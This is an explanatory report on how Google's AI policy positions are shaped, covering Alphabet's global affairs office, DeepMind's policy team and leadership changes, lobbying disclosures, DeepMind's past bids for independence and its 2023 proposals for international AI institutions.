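# Who sets Google's AI policy positions: DeepMind's leadership or Alphabet's global affairs office

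## The people and offices that speak for Google on AI

Google and its parent company, Alphabet, deal with governments on artificial intelligence through two groups. One is the global affairs office, led by Kent Walker, which handles legal matters, government relations and regulation. The other is Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, which has its own policy staff and was formed in 2023 when DeepMind merged with the Google Brain team.

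DeepMind's leaders have called for international institutions to oversee AI, while Google has asked Washington for lighter rules. In *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, published on DeepMind's website in May 2024, Tom Lue, who now heads the laboratory's policy team, urged governments to cooperate on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. Two years later, in *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists*, the campaign group Tech Oversight counted Google among the companies pushing for blanket federal preemption, a national law that would override the states' AI laws.

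### Walker's global affairs office

Walker, a former federal prosecutor who joined Google in 2006, is President of Global Affairs at Google and Alphabet. He still has that title in Google's list of company blog authors, which already reflects an August 2026 reorganisation of DeepMind. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance describes his remit as content policy, government and regulatory affairs, and legal, risk and compliance work. The charity Evidence Action adds responsible innovation in its profile, *Kent Walker*. Google gives the broadest description on its author page, also titled *Kent Walker*, where he "oversees the company's engagement with governments around the world." This one-line biography is thin evidence for a chain of command, although read literally it would cover every meeting between a DeepMind researcher and a minister.

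Walker, who is in charge of Google's lobbyists, also has a part in its internal rules for AI. According to GASA, he oversaw the creation of the AI Principles in 2018, the company's published commitments about its own AI work, and then became chair of its AI Responsibility Council. This suggests that Google does not divide safety and lobbying neatly between DeepMind and Walker's office. GASA does not give the council's members or powers, so his chairmanship is not evidence that he approved or blocked any particular decision.

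The government affairs and public policy team under Karan Bhatia handles Google's daily contact with officials. Bhatia, a former deputy US trade representative, joined Google in 2018. *Karan Bhatia* (2023), a profile from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, describes him as principal policy adviser to Google's chief executive, board and senior management. If that is still accurate, government affairs can take any policy question, including those on AI, directly to the company's leadership.

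Under Bhatia, John Connell runs government affairs in the United States and Canada. Google hired him in January 2026, when he was chief of staff to Todd Young, a Republican senator prominent on AI and quantum computing, as Axios' *Google taps Sen. Todd Young chief for top government affairs role* (2026) first reported. His predecessor, Mark Isakowitz, held the job from 2019 to 2025 and left to run another Republican senator's office. Connell's job covers national, state and local governments as well as advocacy groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Taps Senate GOP Aide to Run US, Canada Government Affairs* (2026). It therefore includes both state and federal AI bills.

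Alphabet's global affairs office also handles AI questions itself. Scott Deutchman, one of its senior advisers, covers US agencies on issues that include artificial intelligence and export controls, according to a profile published by Silicon Flatirons, the University of Colorado's technology policy centre. Both DeepMind and the global affairs office therefore have staff whose job includes talking to officials about AI.

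### DeepMind's policy team

Lue is Vice President of Frontier AI Global Affairs and oversees three groups: legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance, according to *Tom Lue*, a speaker biography from Stanford University. The biography also lists a clerkship with Justice Sonia Sotomayor at the Supreme Court, a role advising the White House from its budget office, and legal posts at Google, at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, and at DeepMind, where he was general counsel. This history makes it hard to see him as representing DeepMind against Alphabet.

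Owen Larter works on the public side of the team. He was Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs in June 2026, when he recorded an interview for a Lawfare podcast (Frazier and Larter (2026), in *Scaling Laws*). Others on the team develop its positions, including Sebastien Krier, whose page at the research training programme MATS, *Sebastien Krier (Seb)*, lists him as policy development and strategy manager, responsible for shaping DeepMind's policies on the governance of frontier AI. Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, also has a role in policy. When Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, announced the appointment, he wrote that Sekhon would partner with him on strategy "cutting across research, commercialization, policy and more" (CRN, *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader*).

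Google has not disclosed whom Lue reports to, and the answer affects who decides its AI policy positions. He could plausibly report to either the head of DeepMind or Walker. If he reports to the head of DeepMind, Walker can argue with the laboratory's policy team but cannot direct it. If he reports to Walker, whose department covers legal and government affairs across Google and Alphabet and whose title resembles Lue's, DeepMind's policy team is a specialist branch of global affairs based in the laboratory. Lue could also have two managers, one for daily work and another for professional matters, as can happen in a large company.

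The August 2026 reorganisation did not clarify who speaks for Google on AI. Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory. In the staff messages that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), Sundar Pichai wrote that Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, but did not mention law or public policy. They may have been too minor for a memo about models, or they may have stayed closer to Hassabis, whose new job mostly involves the outside world.

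### Pichai and Manyika

Pichai is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, and he is the only person with documented working ties to both sides. Kavukcuoglu reports to him, and ITU describes Bhatia's job as advising him. Hassabis wrote to staff that he would keep working closely with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters". Hassabis uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Pichai is therefore the obvious person to settle a disagreement between Walker's office and DeepMind about a position. Nobody outside the company can tell how often such disagreements reach him.

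James Manyika belongs to neither DeepMind's leadership nor the global affairs office. He is Senior Vice President for Research, Labs, Technology and Society, a role that covers AI's effects on the world. He matters here mainly because he and Hassabis signed the February 2025 announcement of revised AI Principles, although Walker had overseen the original version. The people who sign a Google position on AI can therefore come from outside the office one would expect to be responsible for it.

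### How a position is drafted

Larter's interview in June 2026 covered policy formation inside frontier AI companies, international coordination and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading laboratories. Lawfare's published summary mentions policy formation but does not describe DeepMind's procedure. Google has not published an account of who drafts, reviews and signs off on a policy paper.

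On 29 May 2026 Google advertised for a senior person in London to help build what it called an executive policy engagement function (Google's *Executive Policy Engagement Lead, DeepMind* (2026)). The hire would draft briefing materials, "speech content, and policy narratives" for DeepMind's executives, travel with them as political counsel, and look for engagements with governments and think tanks. They would also work closely with the communications team and several executive offices. In a companion notice for a more junior post, *Executive Policy Engagement Manager, DeepMind*, Google asks for experience in drafting speeches or policy positions for top executives. The duties include talking points and "tailored narratives and messaging".

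According to both notices, this work is meant to keep executives' outside communications consistent. A speech by Hassabis or Kavukcuoglu may therefore start with a staff member, go through an executive's office and the communications team, and reach the speaker late. Most large organisations produce speeches this way, and it does not make the views any less the speaker's own. Hassabis was talking about the risks of AGI long before these jobs were advertised. Still, the process is a reason to be cautious about treating a phrase in a DeepMind speech as one scientist's private conviction.

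The junior notice also lists experience with AI policy in a "matrixed global organization" among its preferred qualifications. In a matrixed organization, people answer to more than one line of authority, for instance to a laboratory and to a company-wide function. The phrase is a small clue that DeepMind's policy staff also deal with other parts of the company, though it is partly recruitment boilerplate. Neither notice shows whether Walker's office must approve a DeepMind text before it is released. Knowing whether the office has that veto would reveal the most about who decides, but there is almost no public evidence on it.

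### Google's lobbying disclosures

Federal lobbying is easier to trace because the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations with in-house lobbyists to report each quarter what they spent and which issues they raised. Google files through a subsidiary, Google Client Services LLC, and Connell signs the reports. He digitally signed the one for the second quarter of 2026, Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026), on 20 July, so federal lobbying is clearly the business of the global affairs office. The lobbyists named on AI matters include Ed An, Andrew Ladner and Frannie LaSala, but not Lue or Larter.

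Google spent $3.57 million on lobbying in that quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta spent $5.99 million, Microsoft $2.69 million, Anthropic nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Google had spent $2.86 million in the first quarter, according to the filing that the data firm Quiver Quantitative copied. Its total for the two quarters was $6.43 million, roughly the pace of 2025, when Alphabet spent $13.10 million, a Bloomberg figure repeated in the newsletter article *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent the most of the large technology companies, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), so Google spent no more than that.

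These sums cover everything Google lobbies on, from online advertising to tax, and the law does not ask for a separate figure for AI. The list of issues is more informative. AI turns up in many parts of the second-quarter report:

- On science and technology, the entries include "AI principles", generative AI, the CREATE AI Act, the TEST AI Act, a bill on the transparency of foundation models, the Great American AI Act and the American Leadership in AI Act.
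- On trade with foreign countries, there is a cluster of bills about advanced chips and remote access to them, among them the Chip Security Act, the GAIN AI Act and the Remote Access Security Act. Google designs chips and rents out computing power, so it has a direct commercial stake here.
- Consumer protection covers the safety and privacy of generative AI, several bills on chatbots and children, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.
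- Copyright, patents, health, schools and the workforce each have AI entries too.

If a bill is on the list, Google's lobbyists raised it with Congress. The form has no box for a position, so the report does not show whether they wanted the bill passed, changed or blocked. The AI entries list contacts only with the Senate and the House of Representatives. By contrast, Axios reported that Anthropic disclosed meetings in the same quarter with officials at the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

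Which company files the lobbying disclosures may explain some of what is absent from them. Google moved its in-house lobbyists into a subsidiary, Google Client Services, in early 2020. *Google ‘Shell Game’ Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View*, published in August 2025 by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, argued that the move took lobbying by senior executives out of the disclosures. A company that employs a lobbyist must also report the cost of the time its executives spend lobbying. After the move, no one left at Google spent enough time on lobbying to have to register (the threshold is 20 per cent of an employee's time), and the executives were not employees of the subsidiary.

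Google's reported spending fell from $2.74 million in the last quarter of 2019 to $1.8 million in the next. The company also attributed its lower numbers to a reorganisation of government affairs and the pandemic, and called the subsidiary "a technical change" that fully complies with the law. The pandemic is a weak explanation for that drop, since most of the quarter had passed before American offices closed. Cuts to outside firms explain only part of the longer decline. Annual spending fell by $13.7 million between 2018 and 2020, while the twelve firms Google dropped had earned a total of $1.8 million in 2018. William Luneburg, a law professor who co-edited a standard manual on the Act, told the group that the arrangement was a "shell game" that the law does not permit. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on that.

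Tech Transparency Project calculated that one week of lobbying by Pichai in 2022 would have obliged Google to report at least $4.3 million, more than it reported for the whole second quarter of 2026. That figure is somewhat inflated because Pichai's 2022 pay included a stock award meant to cover three years, but even a third of it would be hard to overlook in a quarterly report. Executives do meet officials. In 2019 the company was already reorganising its policy office so that top executives as well as policy staff would build relationships with governments, according to Reuters' *Google policy head retools team for global lobbying push* (2019).

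DeepMind's Lue and Larter may speak to members of Congress even though they are not on the list of lobbyists. They may do so too seldom to count as lobbyists, or the filing may omit them because they work for a different part of the company. The same goes for Hassabis, whose conversations with heads of government probably matter more to Google than any number of meetings with congressional staff.

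Outside lobbying firms file their own reports, and one recorded in the U.S. Senate database in July 2026 covers antitrust bills and lists Google Client Services as the client. States keep separate registers. State of Wisconsin's *Google LLC and its Affiliates* lists Google itself as the registered body and names Pichai as chief executive. Trade associations speak for their members without any one company signing, and Walker sits on the executive committee of one, TechNet. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) puts federal lobbying spending by eleven large technology and AI companies and their main associations at $41.8 million in the first half of 2026.

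### How to tell who wrote a position

Little of Google's internal process is public, so the best evidence comes from its policy positions, though each kind of evidence can mislead: who signed a text, where and when it appeared, who reported to whom at the time, and which policies it recommended.

A signature shows who answers for a text, not who wrote it. Connell is responsible for the accuracy of the lobbying report he signed, but he surely did not fill in every detail himself, and DeepMind hires people to draft speech content for its executives. Still, senior people rarely sign a position they are unwilling to defend, and a joint signature from two departments is fairly good evidence that both agreed to it. When a company filing is unsigned, it is harder to tell who was behind it. The default guess is that government affairs produced it, since filings are that office's job, but DeepMind's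 staff could have supplied whole sections.

The site where a statement appears suggests its intended audience, but doesn't reliably show which office produced it. Lue's post on the Seoul summit ran on DeepMind's own website, where researchers and safety-minded officials would probably find it, while a submission to a US agency is written for American regulators. DeepMind's leaders also write for Google's corporate blog, which lists Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu among its featured authors, along with Walker, and published the August 2026 messages to DeepMind's staff. A text on Google's site therefore need not come from global affairs, and Walker's lawyers may have reviewed a text on DeepMind's site before it was published.

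Publication dates alone don't show whether one group followed the other. In June 2026 a Google white paper proposed an industry-funded regulator for frontier AI, and in July Hassabis proposed a body to test frontier models. DeepMind may have been adding detail to the company's proposal, but both texts could equally have come from one internal discussion, or the later one could have been drafted first. Outside events and deadlines also explain a lot of the timing. Lue's post came out the day before the Seoul summit opened, and lobbying reports arrive in July because the law requires it.

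Reporting lines show who had the power to overrule whom, but not whether anyone used it. They also change. Kavukcuoglu began reporting to Pichai as head of DeepMind in August 2026, so that line has no bearing on a position from 2023 or 2025, when Hassabis ran the laboratory. Google has not disclosed the reporting line that would help most in understanding the role of Lue's team.

The content of two texts is the strongest evidence when they address the same question. If DeepMind told a government that a given test of dangerous models should be compulsory, and global affairs told the same government that it should be voluntary, the company would have contradicted itself, and the question would be which side prevailed. Such clear contradictions are rare, and more often the texts concern different levels of government. A company that wants a single regulator can consistently support an international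 body for the most dangerous systems and ask Congress to stop each state from writing its own rules. It is harder to establish whether the company would accept a strict regulator. The relevant evidence is in the details of what it proposes: which duties would bind, who would enforce them, and what would happen to existing laws before the new body was ready.

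## DeepMind's power inside Alphabet, from 2014 to 2026

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Since then its leaders have had two sources of formal power over Google's conduct, the promises Google made when it bought the company and their authority as managers of the laboratory. By 2021 the promises had achieved very little. Hassabis's authority grew in 2023, when Google put him in charge of its combined AI research. In August 2026 he handed day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu.

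Much of this history comes from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so the book probably leans towards Hassabis's view of events. This is less of a concern for the story of his fight with Google. Mallaby told Jack Goldsmith, in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, that he learned of it through leaks from other people, and that Hassabis's general counsel then tried to tell him he was not allowed to publish it.

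### The conditions of the 2014 sale

Mallaby told Goldsmith that Hassabis sold DeepMind on the conditions that Google would not use its AI for military purposes and that an ethics committee separate from Google's corporate leadership would oversee the technology. In a second interview, printed in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, Mallaby said that Hassabis had made the oversight board a requirement for the sale. Both accounts are an author's spoken summaries, and neither company has published the contract.

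In 2019, 9to5Google relayed a more specific version from a magazine profile, which relied on a person familiar with the transaction. By this account, the two sides signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

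If the report is right, DeepMind's founders had won a remarkable concession, because their parent company had agreed that it could not decide alone how to use AGI, the most valuable thing DeepMind might ever make. But nobody had built AGI yet, and the clause would take effect only after someone decided that a given system qualified. It gave the board no obvious say over the ordinary products and contracts that came before, so in those years the ban on military use was the condition that mattered.

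The board also made most sense if only one laboratory was developing frontier AI. Hassabis expected a single laboratory to do so for all of humanity, with one united team of scientists, Mallaby told Faster, Please!. People in the field call this the singleton scenario. A lone laboratory could test a system 25 times before releasing it, and a board that controlled the laboratory would in effect control the technology. Once several companies were racing, the board could keep DeepMind's system off the market but not anyone else's. Mallaby called the assumption of a single laboratory crazy in retrospect, but noted that in 2010 all the world's strong believers in AI could fit into one conference in San Francisco.

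### The missing ethics board

Gizmodo reported in 2017 that, three and a half years after the sale, outsiders still did not know who sat on the promised AI Ethics Board or what it had done. DeepMind had just launched a research unit on the ethics of AI to study subjects such as economic impacts and the management of AI risk. Its advisory fellows included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Diane Coyle, the computer scientist Edward Felten and Christiana Figueres, the convener of a climate campaign. Their advisory role gave them no power to stop a Google product or turn down a contract.

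Mallaby attributes the silence to Google, which he told Goldsmith "kind of reneged on the deal at the point of sale". That is hard to reconcile with the 2019 report, which described the agreement as if it were still in force. Perhaps Google signed the contract but never set up a board independent enough to use it. This would fit Mallaby's remark to Faster, Please! that Hassabis later fought to enforce the agreement, which he could not have done if there were no agreement. Or a board of insiders may have existed and rarely done anything. In either case, DeepMind's leaders would have had no independent body to which they could take a dispute with Google.

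In 2019, Google appointed an external council, separate from the board promised to DeepMind, to discuss its AI work, including military applications. The council's eight members were due to meet four times that year, but Google cancelled it in April, after barely more than a week, amid a controversy over several of them (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*).

Later that month, Google was also dissolving a British panel that had reviewed DeepMind's work with the National Health Service since 2016, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. The panel was the closest DeepMind has come to having a functioning outside review board, though it covered only healthcare. The external council collapsed over its membership, which is weak evidence that Google's management disliked oversight itself. Still, the review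 that remained was mostly internal, such as the AI Responsibility Council that Walker came to chair.

### The bid for a separate legal structure

From 2016 to 2019 Hassabis fought Google's leadership in private over the safety board. Mallaby told Goldsmith that the effort, code-named Project Mario, was meant to get the independent oversight Hassabis thought he had secured in 2014. In the interview with Faster, Please!, Mallaby called it a three-year legal battle. No lawsuit became public, so "legal" probably means that lawyers argued over the contract and what form DeepMind should take.

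DeepMind's leaders proposed several options to Google, including a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. A partial spinout would have made DeepMind a separate company in which Google kept a stake. A non-profit structure would typically have bound DeepMind's directors to a stated purpose instead of to Alphabet's shareholders.

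Either change could have settled many questions about who speaks for whom. A separate DeepMind could have turned down a defence contract that Google wanted. It could also have filed its own comments with governments and hired its own lobbyists, and any disagreement with Google about a bill would have been public. As a division of Google, DeepMind can publish policy papers, but Google decides what to support.

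Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021, according to Singh. Sundar Pichai, who had run Alphabet as well as Google since December 2019, was in charge at the time. Mallaby puts the end of the fight somewhat earlier, saying it faded after 2019. The demand for a safety board may have lapsed while talks about corporate structure continued, or Mallaby may have been speaking loosely.

Money is the most convincing reason for the refusal. The Verge reported in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* that Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and badly wanted some commercial return on its researchers. After a spinout, Google might have kept paying much of DeepMind's costs while giving up control over the work it funded. DeepMind's founders had some leverage, because they could have left and many of their staff might have followed, but they don't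 seem to have used it. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman left DeepMind at the end of 2019, but he went to a policy job at Google.

Hassabis's original condition was a committee separate from Google's corporate leadership. Under the 2021 settlement, Singh reported, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Such a board might still have taken safety seriously, but most of its members would work for Google, which the 2014 terms were supposed to restrain.

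### "A seat at the table"

After losing the argument, Hassabis changed his mind about how to gain influence. He told Mallaby that if he embraced Google, joined the team and understood the pressures on a corporation, he would have "a seat at the table" and could speak up for safety when it counted. Mallaby described this to Goldsmith as "a sort of flimsy scaffolding of reassurance for an alarmed world".

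He is right that nobody outside can check it. A contract can be read and enforced, but informal influence depends on who else is in the discussion and whether they listen. It still has some value, and Mallaby gave the best example. In 2023 Hassabis privately suggested to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that he convene an international discussion of AI safety and invite everybody, including the Chinese. Mallaby learned this from people such as Sunak's advisers, not from Hassabis. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit that November, with China present.

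Hassabis could do that without an ethics board or a separate company, as long as the prime minister was willing to talk to him. The episode also shows why signed documents give an incomplete picture of who shapes policy. Google's lobbyists may have known about the conversation or even helped arrange it, but there is no public record either way.

His influence on Google looks weaker, at least on the other condition of the sale. Google dropped its public pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-signed. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google signed a deal in April 2026 letting the Pentagon use Gemini, its family of AI models, on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. That is very far from the ban on military use that Mallaby describes. Hassabis may have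 changed his mind, or he may have objected in private and lost, but it is hard to treat him as a bystander when he co-signed the 2025 announcement.

An ethics board like the one he wanted in 2014 would have been an obvious place to argue about the Pentagon deal. Without one, Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned in June 2026, had to appeal to people individually. He spent months asking senior figures, some of them outside Google, to help keep the company away from autonomous weapons, and nearly all declined, he wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. According to Nolan, he tried to enlist Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist.

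### The 2023 merger with Google Brain

In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and made Hassabis chief executive of the combined group. Before the merger, Google's in-house researchers regularly developed AI features for consumer products, such as the Night Sight camera mode, as 9to5Google noted in 2019. Google could therefore release a good deal of AI without consulting DeepMind.

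The merger brought most of that work under Hassabis. In its account of its history, Google DeepMind credits Brain with the image generator Imagen, a speech model that covers more of the world's languages, and robots directed by a large language model. The new laboratory also had what the company calls "unparalleled computing infrastructure". From then on, Google depended on Hassabis's organisation for its frontier models. As a manager, he had more power over Google than the 2014 contract had ever given him.

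A year later, he also gained some of the people who check models. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that he was moving the Responsible AI teams in Google's research division to DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to the company's central trust and safety group.

In exchange, Hassabis lost any realistic prospect of spinning DeepMind out. After the merger, a spinout would have taken away the models behind Google's main products, whereas in 2019 Google would have lost a research laboratory that was losing money. In his August 2026 note to staff, published with Pichai's, Hassabis wrote that the laboratory had become "the AI engine room of Google", with Gemini powering the AI features in search and an app with more than 950 million monthly users. The phrase is apt because the laboratory supplies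 Google's AI but does not set the company's direction.

Running the laboratory also gave Hassabis commercial obligations that were hard to reconcile with his stated views. DeepMind releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mallaby told Goldsmith that Hassabis considers such models dangerous because nobody can control them after release. Mallaby raised the word "hypocrisy", then conceded that the race would go on if Hassabis quit. In his note, Pichai celebrated more than 900 million downloads of Gemma, Google's open-weight family. Hassabis could fairly reply that Gemma models are smaller and less capable than the Gemini models, whose weights Google keeps private, but that defense weakens as small models improve.

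### The two notes of 5 August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist while continuing to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took charge of DeepMind as a senior vice president, and nobody took the title of chief executive.

In their notes to staff that day, Pichai and Hassabis both presented the change as something Hassabis wanted. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending much of his time on outside engagements, and that the two had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis focus fully on "actively shaping the future of AGI". Hassabis wrote that he had decided to hand over daily operations to have "the time and space to focus on the big picture". He also kept his work with Pichai on AGI strategy.

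Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, Hassabis added, "as they have been for a while". This implies that he had stepped back from the company's most important models before August. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time, and another said they had never seen him walking around the Gemini area of the office. A Google spokesperson replied that he was present and regularly visited headquarters in Mountain View, California. The reorganisation may have formalised an existing division of labour. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) described it in much the same way on the day.

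Policy was probably not the main reason for the change. Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had promised for June, was still unreleased, and Google was behind its rivals in coding. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Dan Shipper, an outside observer, thought Hassabis cared more about other research, such as models that simulate the physical world. An engineer told Nolan that a huge reorganisation is Google's usual answer when something underperforms. If Pichai mainly wanted better models sooner, nobody may have thought much about how the change would affect DeepMind's influence on policy.

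Jeff Dean announced his departure on the same day. He and several colleagues were starting Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a legally stated public purpose). Google would invest in the company and supply computing power, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google said the two moves were unconnected.

Dean's new company looks similar to the partial spinout that Alphabet had refused DeepMind. Nolan reported that Dean said working outside a public company left room for decisions that might not serve its purest financial interests. DeepMind's leaders had wanted similar freedom, but Dean had to leave Alphabet to get it, and he did not take Gemini with him.

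### Whether the new role adds to Hassabis's influence

There is a good case that Hassabis came out ahead. A chief executive with a late model and restless staff has little time to meet foreign ministers. Hassabis had published his proposal for a testing body only a month earlier, and the new role gave him time to promote it. As Alphabet's chief scientist, he also has a title at the parent company and can raise AGI with Pichai directly. His advice to Sunak did not depend on setting Gemini's release date, and governments will presumably still want to hear from a Nobel laureate who started one of the leading laboratories.

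The published notes are vaguer about what he can decide. Hassabis wrote that he would "advise" Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "work closely" with Pichai and "help influence" what was to come. These are all ways of persuading other people. The chair of an independent company usually leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive, but the notes mention no DeepMind board. They also do not give Hassabis a veto over a model release or a budget for policy work, or specify who speaks for the company if he and Kavukcuoglu disagree. However, the notes are upbeat memos to staff, and an unpublished agreement could give him more power than they mention.

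Hassabis will not spend all the time he gained on policy. Pichai wrote of Hassabis's "full attention", but in the note printed below Pichai's, Hassabis said he would also be "leaning into" his role at Isomorphic and called human health the most important use of AI. His new roles do not resolve an older tension described in *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's biography on the forum LessWrong. Hassabis thinks of himself as a pure scientist, but he also wants to play a pivotal part in how humanity deals with machine intelligence. The reviewer asks whether he can do both or is dividing his effort in a way that hurts his chances.

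Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that authority was moving from London to Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works, and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence without a chief executive of its own. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". An unnamed source in the AI industry told The Verge that it was "a sign of Demis' loss of influence". Google disputed that power was shifting and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

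These opinions are anonymous, and some came from tired people during a difficult summer, so they deserve limited weight. The change in reporting lines is firmer evidence. When Hassabis told governments in July 2026 that someone should test frontier models before release, he ran the laboratory that would have to hand over its models, and he could have told his staff to begin at once. Since August he has had to persuade Kavukcuoglu or Pichai, who both have release dates to worry about. Governments can still learn from his views, but his statements are now a less reliable guide to what Google will do.

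He had limited power to give up. Even as chief executive he answered to Pichai, and running the laboratory had not brought back the safety board or the ban on military use. He mainly lost the ability to delay a model, move researchers onto safety work, or offer a government early access without asking permission. How often he used that ability between 2023 and 2026 is not public. On balance, the reorganisation probably made him a more active advocate with less power.

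### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

Three weeks after the two notes, a second change added to the case that DeepMind was losing power. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into the global affairs organisation in early September. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) reported that the news came from the Wall Street Journal, which had seen the internal email. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users.

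Shopifreaks also reported that staff told managers the move would make them less independent and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Google will find the second objection harder to answer, because Pichai justified moving responsibility staff into DeepMind in 2024 by saying they needed to be close to the models. Google owes its staff an explanation of why it is now better for them to work further from the developers.

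Google moved the testers from Kavukcuoglu's organisation to the department that also runs its lobbying, rather than to an audit department or a board with outside members. Taking them out of his organisation could protect them, since he had a late model and a mandate to speed up, and testers whose boss is late with a launch are under pressure to find nothing. Banks and drug companies often separate the people who check a product from the people who have to ship it for the same reason. But the department that runs lobbying has its own reasons to prefer some findings to others, particularly when Congress is considering which tests to make compulsory.

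Before the transfer, global affairs depended on DeepMind for much of its knowledge of what dangerous-capability tests can and cannot detect. With the team, Walker's department could draft a technical position on testing using its own experts. DeepMind would still have the researchers who build the models, and Tom Lue's policy team may have stayed where it was, since neither report on the transfer mentions it. But a DeepMind leader who disagreed with the lobbyists about weapons testing would now be arguing with a department that employs the people who ran the tests.

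## DeepMind's calls for international AI institutions

The most detailed plan for international AI oversight to come out of Google DeepMind is *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a research paper from July 2023, three months after the merger with Google Brain. It describes four possible bodies, from a panel of scientists to an organisation that might inspect data centres. Over the next three years, Demis Hassabis called for similar bodies in interviews and speeches, usually in a sentence or two. Neither the paper nor his remarks gave much detail about what Google would have to do.

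### Who wrote the 2023 paper

Three of the eleven authors, Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe, worked at DeepMind. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and most of the others were academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager of Oxford's school of government.

The paper doesn't say that it represents DeepMind's position, but it also lacks the disclaimer companies often add to such papers, that the views are the authors' own. It thanks 21 people for "discussion and input", including Kent Walker, the head of global affairs, Sebastien Krier, of DeepMind's policy team, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival laboratory Anthropic. With Clark among them, the thanks can't mean that everyone on the list endorsed the paper, but Walker's inclusion suggests that he knew about the work before it came out.

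DeepMind promoted the paper as its own. On 11 July 2023, Ho presented it on the laboratory's website as "our latest paper" (*Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, 2023). The post's subtitle includes the term "white paper", which companies and governments use for policy proposals, but Ho wrote at the end that he hoped "this research" would contribute to a growing conversation. The ideas also appeared on the AI blog of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In August, Ho summarised them for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, where his byline listed him on DeepMind's AGI Strategy and Governance Team (*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, 2023). DeepMind evidently wanted officials to read the paper, whether or not it agreed with every proposal.

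### The four proposed institutions

The argument for going beyond national rules is that AI and its harms cross borders. A model built in one country can help someone make a chemical weapon in another, where regulators may have no power over the developer. Ho and colleagues added that governments may regulate their own companies too lightly for fear of falling behind.

The proposed Commission on Frontier AI would gather experts to assess what advanced AI can do, what dangers it poses and how to manage them. It would be modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments. The commission would inform policy without prescribing it, so Google would have no new rules to follow. Google might have to lend some staff, because the authors wanted leading experts, many of whom work for companies.

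They doubted that the commission would have enough science to review, because research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce in 2023, whereas the latest IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers. Governments might also push the experts towards conclusions that suited national interests. A global panel would have more legitimacy but find it harder to agree. They also thought that less formal scientific panels might respond faster.

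The Advanced AI Governance Organization would matter most to Google. It would set safety standards for the most capable models, help countries adopt them, and perhaps check that they had done so. The checks could be mild or severe:

- Governments or developers could report on themselves, as countries do under the Paris climate agreement. Google might have to register its large training runs.
- The organisation could monitor national regulators. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, and the International Civil Aviation Organization both do this. Google would then face much the same rules in many countries.
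- Inspectors could look for large data centres and visit them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. Google would have to let them in.

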